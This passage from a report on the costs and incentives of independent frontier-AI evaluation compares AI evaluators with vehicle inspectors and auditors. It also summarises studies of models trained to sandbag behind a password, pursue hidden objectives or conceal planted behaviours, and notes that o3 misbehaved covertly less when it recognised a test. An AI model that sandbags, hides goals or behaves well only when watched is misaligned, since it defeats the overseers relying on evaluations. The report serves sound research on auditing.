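Air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived. This is less certain than the change in pass rates, because the government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, so more traffic may explain part of the rise. Inspections also became 26% shorter, which could mean better service or less careful work.

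Two inspection stations in a town became lenient even though officials made unannounced visits every week. In theory, they should have been able to stay honest, because they share a fixed number of drivers and charge the same price whether they are strict or lenient. Leniency gains them nothing if both do it, and it puts their contracts at risk. Because of this leniency, Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single company, chosen by tender, so that companies compete for the contract rather than for drivers. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have such monopolies. Another option is to assign each driver to a station and charge for switching.

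Vehicle emissions in Santiago are roughly estimated to be 31% higher than they would be with a testing monopoly, and without any tests they would be 56% higher than with a monopoly. By that estimate, lenient testing achieves a little under half the emissions reduction that strict testing would.

### Public inspection of financial auditors

After Enron and other accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Until then, audit firms had reviewed each other's work. Companies still pay their own auditors, so this case shows what public oversight can do without a change in who pays.

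Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured whether investors trusted company accounts more once the board began inspecting auditors. The more investors trust a company's figures, the more an unexpectedly good or bad profit should move its share price. The board inspected large audit firms first and phased in small ones over three years, so Gipper and colleagues could compare companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. They also compared American companies with foreign ones listed in the United States, whose auditors the board didn't yet inspect.

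Share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to profit news after inspections began. The staggered start for small auditors helps separate the effect of inspections from that of other parts of the 2002 law, which mostly took effect at different times. But the study measures investors' confidence, which could rise without any improvement in audits. It also doesn't weigh benefits against costs. Two of its three authors had held research or advisory roles at the board.

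Inspections may also have driven out weak auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) passed. These firms had worse inspection reports than those that stayed, and were more likely to have broken the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's rules or avoided review by other firms. Their clients' new auditors were also more likely than the old ones to issue a "going concern" warning, which expresses doubt that the company will survive.

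But Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, judged the same departing firms by their clients' accounts, including how often the clients later had to correct them, and did not find that these firms were worse. The going-concern evidence is also open to doubt, because *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, which uses the board's inspection data, found that audits with such warnings were more likely to be deficient. A warning may protect the auditor from blame rather than show careful work.

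Some buyers do use the inspection results. A company that sells new shares usually has to offer them below the market price. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that this discount was larger if the PCAOB had found the company's small auditor deficient. A poor inspection report can therefore cost an auditor's clients money, which gives them a reason to want their auditor to get a better report.

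Inspections also seem to make audits more expensive. The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* suggests that this schedule has split small and midsize firms into two tiers of quality and fees, and that the firms inspected more often do more rigorous audits. Clients therefore seem to have received better audits for the higher fees, but none of these studies shows whether the improvement was worth the cost.

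More than 20 years after the reform, serious audit faults remain common. The overall deficiency rate in the board's inspections fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the American Accounting Association (2025). A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, so the accounts may still have been correct. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports further improvement in 2025. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

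### What happened to the certifier of faulty breast implants

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

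PIP went bankrupt, so women with the implants sued the certifier. One German patient sought €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left the question of when a certifier has to pay damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in June 2017.

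A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP's purchasing records mattered in the French litigation because PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

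Liability was much less effective here than in the laboratory experiment on credence goods, where software enforced it. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and patients' chances of winning depended on which country's courts heard the claim, even though the same European rules applied. An inspector deciding how thoroughly to work would have had little idea how much it might have to pay for missing a fraud.

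A duty that begins only when there are warning signs also gives inspectors a reason not to look for them. For example, a certifier that never checks the purchasing records will not notice that the gel is missing from them. European lawmakers later addressed this problem with a 2017 regulation that requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years.

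### When competition and outside checks helped

Competition seems to have lowered quality where the paying customer wanted a favourable result and other people bore most of the harm. Becker and Milbourn mention two markets where researchers found the opposite. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the only established agency, A.M. Best. Competition also had positive effects among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Investors can soon check those forecasts against what happened, whereas a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years.

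The studies disagree about how much competition a market can have before its inspectors become less honest. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, but in Chile a second station was enough to undermine strict testing. One likely reason is that investors can compare an agency's past ratings with later defaults, while nobody can trace air pollution to a particular testing station. A station's reputation therefore matters mainly to drivers, who want their cars to pass.

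Public checks also had mixed results. American audits probably improved, while Chilean stations stayed lenient despite weekly visits. The difference may be due to what officials examined. The American board reviews the evidence behind individual audits. Chilean officials mostly check equipment and premises, and only sometimes follow a vehicle through its inspection. Gujarat's back-checks repeated the original measurements.

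### How frontier AI evaluation differs

An AI evaluator with three large clients would risk far more of its income by issuing one unwelcome report than a New York garage, which did roughly 600 emissions tests a year, risked by failing one car. Chile's experience also suggests that leniency becomes a problem when a developer can choose between just two evaluators. A monopoly would be less of a remedy than in Chile, where drivers have to pass the test even if they dislike a strict station. If developers are free to refuse outside testing, they would have power over even a sole evaluator.

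Leniency would also be hard to prove with so few evaluations. In the earlier example, the high-quality evaluator found unsafe behaviour in 12% of the models it tested and the low-quality one in 2%. Detecting that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 100 evaluations from each, or more than 30 years at three evaluations a year.

Barahona and colleagues could follow the same car through the same test year after year. AI evaluators test new models with new methods, so a change in their findings could come from the model, the method or the evaluator's standards. An evaluator's good record on last year's tests is also weaker evidence of skill than a rating agency's record over decades.

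AI evaluation has no agreed pass mark. Garages had to cheat to pass a car that exceeded the legal emissions limit, but an AI evaluator can be lenient without writing anything false, by choosing an easier test, stopping elicitation early or softening its conclusion. The lack of a standard would also make liability harder to enforce, because a court would first have to decide what a competent evaluator should have done. Judges in the PIP case reached different conclusions even though they could compare the certifier's conduct with written duties.

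These differences strengthen the case for some public testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine inspection systems, mostly American. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where possible harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain and developers' claims were costly to verify. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio equipment, private companies do the checking and officials only oversee them.

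Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private evaluators could handle black-box tests and reviews of a developer's security and management, under public oversight. Their comparison of industries shows who does the work in each one but doesn't measure how well the inspections succeed.

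## What it costs to detect unsafe behaviour in a frontier model

Bova and colleagues set the extra cost of good evaluation at one arbitrary unit. Converting that unit to dollars requires knowing how often evaluators detect a flaw when there is one, and how much they spend looking for it. Researchers have measured detection by planting a flaw and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

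### Blind tests with planted flaws

Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, roughly to please the system that scored it during training, and asked four teams to find the flaw. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one that couldn't examine the model's internal workings or its training data. All four teams looked for the same flaw in the same model, though, so the 75% success rate reflects that flaw more than the ability of auditors in general.

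Later in 2025, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether auditors could solve a harder problem, spotting "sandbagging", which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team trained five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

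| Round | Time allowed | What the auditors could do | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 person-hours | Send prompts, read transcripts, measure internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| Second | 80 more person-hours | Also retrain the models | 2 of 5 |

In the first round, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They therefore judged one of the five models correctly, whereas accusing every model would have got two right.

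Retraining helped more than anything else the auditors tried. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. That hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the restored performance shows it. But evaluators need permission to retrain the model, which they seldom get.

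In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them run thousands of audits. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of every audit.

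| Tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many varied openings for the target to answer or continue | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Adding a tool often made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good clues when tested alone, but the agent underused the tools, couldn't separate the clues from the noise, or failed to turn the clues into a correct guess.

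Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they had trained a model on documents describing it, the best tool found it in about 85% of audits. The overall average implies that the tool succeeded in only about 31% of audits when they had trained the model on example conversations instead. The type of behaviour also mattered. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

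### Why natural flaws may be easier or harder to find

These results come closest to measured detection rates for AI evaluation, but Taylor and colleagues decline to derive a rate from theirs. If one of two sandbagging models is caught, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Measuring a detection rate of 60% to within ten percentage points would require testing on around 90 independent flaws. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 distinct behaviours, so its averages depend heavily on which behaviours the researchers chose.

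A larger set of planted flaws would fix that problem, but the flaws might still not resemble natural ones. Some are probably too easy, since a model that underperforms until it is given a password may respond to retraining more readily than one that has its own reasons for underperforming. Others may be too hard, because their makers designed them to fool auditors. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models could do it without reasoning about it, and an auditor who read their reasoning would find no sign of it. A model that sandbagged without such training might write out its plan where an auditor could read it.

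The auditors in AuditBench also knew that every model had exactly one planted behaviour. Real evaluators don't know whether there is anything to find, so they have to decide when to stop looking. Because AuditBench includes no clean models and doesn't penalise wrong guesses, it can't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues did include honest models, and false alarms were the auditors' main failure.

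In AuditBench, the same agent with the same tools found some behaviours almost every time and others only about a quarter of the time. An evaluator's detection rate therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of danger, which multiplies the cost. The best average in AuditBench is close to the detection rate of 0.6 in the Bova model, but the similarity means little given how much the rate varies between behaviours.

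### How many runs does it take to see a rare failure?

Even an evaluator who knows exactly what to look for may miss unsafe behaviour, because a model can behave well thousands of times before it misbehaves once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests are many orders of magnitude smaller than real use. If a model fails once in a million requests and receives 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, yet a test of 10,000 prompts will probably find nothing.

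Suppose a model misbehaves once in every *N* runs on average, and each run is independent. The chance that it behaves well *n* times in a row is (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*n*/*N*). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs this to fall to 5%, which happens when *n*/*N* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. That requires about 3*N* runs, while a 99% chance requires about 4.6*N*.

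If an evaluator sees no failures in *n* runs, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. METR's standard test of AI ability uses about 1,000 runs, six for each task. A misconduct test of that size with no failures would rule out an overall failure rate above about 0.3% at the same confidence level, but after six runs without a failure on any single task, the failure rate for that task could still be as high as 39%.

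The cost depends on the length of each run. Prices vary widely between models, but at an assumed average of $5 per million tokens read and written, a short question and answer of 2,000 tokens costs one cent. The UK institute's cyber test gave the model 10 million tokens and then 100 million, which would cost $50 and $500 per attempt.

| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Short prompts | Agent tasks, 10 million tokens | Agent tasks, 100 million tokens |
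|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $150 million | $1.5 billion |

For short prompts, an evaluator can afford to look for very rare failures. For long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, detecting even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would exceed most budgets. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as quietly sabotaging a project or disabling oversight, are more likely to appear in long tasks.

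Evaluators also have to notice the failure, so they use other models to flag suspicious transcripts. These models make mistakes. If the flagging model catches half of the real failures, the evaluator needs twice as many runs. If it wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, then 3 million short runs produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 250 hours. At $200 an hour for staff, that comes to $50,000, more than the $30,000 it cost to generate the transcripts.

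Researchers are looking for ways around the 3*N* rule. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates each test question's chance of drawing out a bad answer, then extrapolates from how that chance rises among the riskiest questions. In a 1,000-question test, the rise from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1% can predict the chance for the riskiest question in 100,000. The predictions were accurate for several kinds of bad behaviour, including giving dangerous chemical information, though they could be sensitive to the choice of test questions. The method probably can't help when a model misbehaves only in response to a specific trigger, because harmless questions would show no gradual rise.

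Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a failure takes three steps and each happens one time in 100 once the previous step has occurred, an evaluator can estimate the one-in-a-million probability from a few hundred or a few thousand runs per step. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares such methods for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and calls ordinary sampling computationally infeasible in that range. The chain method needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. A researcher can define such a score for a particular word in an answer, but it's much less clear how to define one for deception.

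### The cost of building tests

An evaluator first needs tasks that are hard enough and work properly. David Rein of METR said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work on measuring AI ability.

METR also pays people to attempt the same tasks, to find out how long the tasks take them. These attempts are called human baselines. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and only successful attempts count towards the estimate. Rein put the cost of baselines for the main set of tasks at at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

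Those figures seem to leave out much of the researchers' own time. A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that several researcher-years went into a still-incomplete set of baselines. At $200 an hour, or $400,000 a year, three researcher-years would cost $1.2 million, far more than the payments to the people who attempted the tasks.

Human baselines become more expensive as models improve. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a task requiring a month of full-time work (160 hours) would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that long, since many would have to leave their jobs to do them.

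Without harder tasks, the results become imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR had just expanded its set of tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. Building tests is therefore more of a running cost than a one-off investment.

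High reliability is even more expensive to measure. METR (2026) estimated that finding the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. This matches the 3*N* rule for failures that happen once in 100 runs. At METR's minimum rate, paying for one human attempt at each task would cost $120,000 for 300 eight-hour tasks and $2.4 million for 300 month-long tasks. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and would never appear to reach 99% reliability.

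Safety tests don't always need human baselines. An evaluator can show that a model lied without knowing how long a person would take to do the task. But claims about dangerous abilities usually need a comparison with people, because a model that helps an expert may be less alarming than one that lets a novice do an expert's work.

### Specialists, security and staff time

Evaluators compete for staff with the companies they test. METR's *Careers* page advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", generous pension contributions and 21 weeks of parental leave, but gives no salary figures. Even if a nonprofit evaluator matches a developer's base salary, its total pay can be lower because it has no shares to offer. It therefore has to attract people who care about the work enough to accept less, or who value its independence.

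Running a standard evaluation also takes more staff time than one would expect from the computing involved. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory. In practice the whole process, including elicitation and repairs, takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several reviewers check every run in which the model may have cheated. METR cites limited capacity as a reason for testing some models late or not at all. In May 2026 it had no published figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

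Deeper investigations take much longer. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, by November 2026, some METR staff had spent "the last few months" studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If such a study took four people three months, staff time alone would cost about $416,000 at $200 an hour.

Keeping developers' secrets is a further expense. Developers won't share an unreleased model with an evaluator that might leak it. METR, which described its precautions in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename. Only the staff testing a model can see its answers, and they work in a separate secret copy of METR's code. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also has a security certification and tests its defences at least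 once a year.

Most security costs are the same whether an evaluator does three evaluations a year or thirty, which puts small evaluators at a disadvantage. For example, if security costs $500,000 a year, it adds $50,000 to each of ten evaluations but $167,000 to each of three. Secrecy also slows the work, because staff can't show a puzzling transcript to a colleague outside the project.

### Models that recognise tests

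If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, evaluators need more runs to see the same failure. Apollo Research measured this change in behaviour in OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. When researchers removed passages in which o3 recognised a test, the share of runs with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another experiment, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

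At those rates the extra cost is small, since an evaluator would need about 22 runs instead of 11 to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. The cost rises quickly as the model recognises more tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, the evaluator needs ten times as many runs as for a model that recognises none. If it recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the problem, and the evaluator has to spend money on better tests instead.

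Evaluators can improve tests by making them more realistic, but reproducing the long histories, irrelevant files and half-finished messages of real work takes skilled people and more tokens per run. They can also try to measure or suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, which requires white-box access and specialists in how models work internally. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of recognition is cheaper but misses many cases. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model showed open signs of test recognition in 0.8% of cases, while methods that examined the model's internal activity showed unspoken signs in 6.5%.

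Apollo Research expects evaluators to do this sort of work in isolated environments, which someone would have to build and maintain, to protect developers' secrets. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it sells evaluations that would benefit from deeper access, but it couldn't have run its experiment with o3 by sending prompts alone.

### Automation and falling prices

AI can already do some of the evaluator's work very cheaply. The agent in AuditBench wrote about 25,000 tokens per audit, which would cost 13 cents at $5 per million tokens, excluding the answers from the model under investigation. Even at several dollars an audit, hundreds of audits would cost less than a week of one specialist's pay. Repeating audits helps to detect a behaviour that the agent finds in a quarter of them, but not one that its methods never reveal. A mixture of tools may help more. The program that supplied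 test conversations lowered the agent's overall success rate, but raised the number of audits in which it spotted deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64.

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, work that costs $50 today would cost less than $4 in a year. This helps evaluators with jobs that an older or smaller model can do, such as flagging suspicious transcripts. It helps less with the main tests, because evaluators usually have to test the newest model, and developers can charge as much for each new model as they did for the last.

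Tests are getting longer too. Lee reported in April 2026 that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every six or seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At those rates, the longest tasks become three to eight times longer each year. People who do human baselines still charge by the hour, so one attempt at a 12-hour task costs $600 at METR's minimum rate, and the equivalent a year later would cost about $2,000 to $4,800. Rein said that running a model on a long task was still much cheaper than paying a person to do it, but expected this to change for very long tasks.

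Automation would matter most if AI could both design and run the tests. For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, which suggests they may also struggle to grade behaviour that has no clear right answer.

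Designing evaluations, the most expensive part of METR's work, could soon become much cheaper if models become comfortably good enough to do it. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for this task, and those of a year earlier "clearly below". People would probably still need to check the designs, because a model might design tests that it, or a closely related model, could pass.

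### Two budgets for one model

The figures below compare a cheap evaluation of one frontier model with a thorough one. They are rough because evaluators rarely publish their costs. Staff cost $200 an hour, or $8,000 a week, including benefits and overheads, and model use costs $5 per million tokens. The right-hand column shows which figures come from evidence and which are assumptions.

| Item | Cheap evaluation | Thorough evaluation | Basis |
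|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, elicitation and report | 2 people, 1 week: $16,000 | 6 people, 8 weeks: $384,000 | Staffing and pay assumed |
| Short prompts, 2,000 tokens each | 10,000 runs: $100 | 3 million runs: $30,000 | Runs from the 3*N* rule for a one-in-a-million failure (thorough only); price and length assumed |
| Agent tasks, 10 million tokens each | 100 runs: $5,000 | 3,000 runs: $150,000 | Runs from the 3*N* rule for a one-in-1,000 failure (thorough only); length from the UK institute's test; price assumed |
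| Agent tasks, 100 million tokens each | None | 100 runs: $50,000 | Length from the UK institute's test; price and number assumed |
| New tests | None | 20 tasks, 2 weeks of staff time each: $320,000 | Assumed |
| Human baselines | None | 3 attempts at each new task, 40 hours each: $120,000 | Minimum of $50 an hour at METR; number and length assumed |
| Reading flagged transcripts | Included in the week above | 405 hours: $81,000 | Assumes false flags on 0.1% of short runs (5 minutes each) and 5% of agent runs (1 hour each) |
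| Security | $10,000 | $50,000 | Assumed share of yearly costs |
| Total | $31,100 | $1,185,000 | |

The cheap evaluation has a 95% chance of detecting a failure that happens about once in 3,300 short prompts or once in 33 agent tasks. A rarer failure could easily go undetected, even if the evaluation's two staff made no mistakes.

People account for about three quarters of the thorough budget and model use for about a fifth. Cutting the price of tokens 13-fold would therefore reduce the total by only 18%, to about $973,000. If the developer let the evaluator use the model for free, the saving would be similar, but the developer could then control how many runs the evaluator did. Using the new tests and baselines for four models instead of one would save more, bringing the cost of each evaluation down to about $855,000. That works only if the tests stay secret and remain adequate for all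 four models.

The total depends most on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to detect in agent tasks. Looking for failures that happen once in 10,000 runs instead of once in 1,000 would take 27,000 more runs and 1,350 more hours of reading, and would raise the budget to about $2.8 million. Model use would then be the largest expense, so falling prices would reduce the total much more.

Nobody has tested either budget against planted flaws, so their detection rates are unknown. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and one model in five were unsafe, the thorough evaluation would catch one more unsafe model for every ten tested. The extra $1.15 million per evaluation would then come to about $11.5 million for each additional unsafe model caught. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm prevented, which could range from a few embarrassing answers to a serious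 attack on a hospital network.

If an evaluator earns the same fee either way, being thorough reduces its profit by $1.15 million. In the earlier calculation, an evaluator with $3 million of future business at stake could justify only $30,000 of extra spending to protect its reputation. At the same odds of exposure, it would need about $115 million at stake to justify the thorough budget. Vigilant pay in the Bova model would have to exceed $1.15 million per evaluation even if the government discovered every miss and the cheap evaluation caught nothing. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, the payment would have to exceed $11.5 million.

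## Who evaluates frontier models and who pays them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* listed all 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and matched each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves.

The other 32% comes to about 166 evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A few foundations, companies and governments provide much of their funding. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

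The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. OpenAI's contract excerpts treat the evaluator's work and the contract's terms as confidential, so an evaluator bound by those terms couldn't publish its fee without permission. FAR.AI, which helped run the sandbagging tests, is a nonprofit that also does paid work. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, says that non-disclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. The map probably shows donations more completely than fees, because nonprofits such as METR name their donors.

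Even so, the finding that most evaluations are internal is fairly safe. If there were 100 more outside evaluations than the cards list, the internal share would still be 57%. But the number of evaluations is a crude measure of who does the work, because an afternoon of prompts counts as much as a two-month investigation. It's also unclear how to count a test that an outsider wrote and a developer ran. OpenAI, for example, includes a virology benchmark from SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, among its independent evaluations.

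### Evaluators that live on donations

METR gets almost all its income from donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies.

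Under the thorough budget worked out earlier, the $71 million committed to METR would pay for about 60 evaluations, though METR also plans to spend it on research and on investigating incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a highly critical essay, reports that METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, so the commitments come to about $2 million per employee. Hiring may now limit METR more than money does.

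METR has become stricter about its donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes its aim as ending a system in which AI companies judge their own work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. It accepts API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,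 Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models in 2026 without taking compensation.

FAR.AI charges developers and, where practical, asks for market rates, because lower fees would subsidise private companies with donors' money. It limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual revenue and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Its main support comes from donors, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes.

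The 10% limit keeps FAR.AI from depending financially on any one client. By the earlier calculation, a greater than 10% chance of exposure would remove its financial reason to hide a client's problems. The limit also keeps paid evaluation small. An organisation with $10 million in revenue could take only $1 million from developers, less than the cost of one thorough evaluation. To sell ten such evaluations a year at cost, it would need about $119 million in total revenue, nearly all of it from other sources.

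### Are free tokens a form of payment?

METR refuses developers' money but uses a significant amount of free tokens from them. SE Gyges argues that the tokens compromise METR's independence, since they are AI companies' main product and METR's supply would be worth many millions of dollars if resold.

Whether free tokens count as payment depends partly on what METR uses them for. An evaluator that uses them to test the developer's model isn't really being paid, much as a food inspector isn't paid by taking a sample. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several developers provided free access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. Those tokens save METR money it would otherwise have to spend, so they are closer to income.

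In the thorough budget, model use cost $230,000, or about a fifth of the total. An evaluator looking for very rare failures in long tasks could need several million dollars' worth of model use. But if METR's free tokens were worth $5 million a year, it could buy a year's supply with 7% of its recent commitments. Supplying them would cost a developer less than the list price, unless it was short of computing capacity.

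METR depends on donors, but its dependence on developers for access to unreleased models is more serious, because it could not buy that access if a developer withdrew it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* similarly argues that METR reduced its dependence on any one donor but still relies on developers that have no legal duty to give it access.

### Evaluators with investors

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that handles a project's money and legal affairs. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company bought the old organisation's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm,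 so investors didn't get donor-funded work for free.

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission first. These directors would hold one seat on a board of three or two on a board of six, so the other directors could still outvote them.

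Apollo also sells, or plans to sell, software that watches AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team that turns its research into products while other staff evaluate models with frontier developers. Customers outside the frontier companies would make Apollo less dependent on any one developer. But Apollo might not want to upset a developer that buys its monitoring software, and alarming evaluations also help it sell monitors. These opposing incentives won't necessarily cancel out.

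Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks and helps protect them from theft. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It also said that it was earning "millions" a year and working with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) quotes a source who said the round valued the company at $450 million.

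Even if Irregular earned $9 million a year, its investors valued it at 50 times its revenue. Occasional evaluations for a handful of frontier developers could hardly justify that price, so the investors must expect much larger sales, probably of security products to ordinary businesses. Co-founder Dan Lahav told TechCrunch that economic activity involving AI agents would break existing security systems at many points. Frontier evaluations may be most valuable to Irregular because they help it learn about new threats early and build a reputation that helps sell its other products.

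### Consultancies

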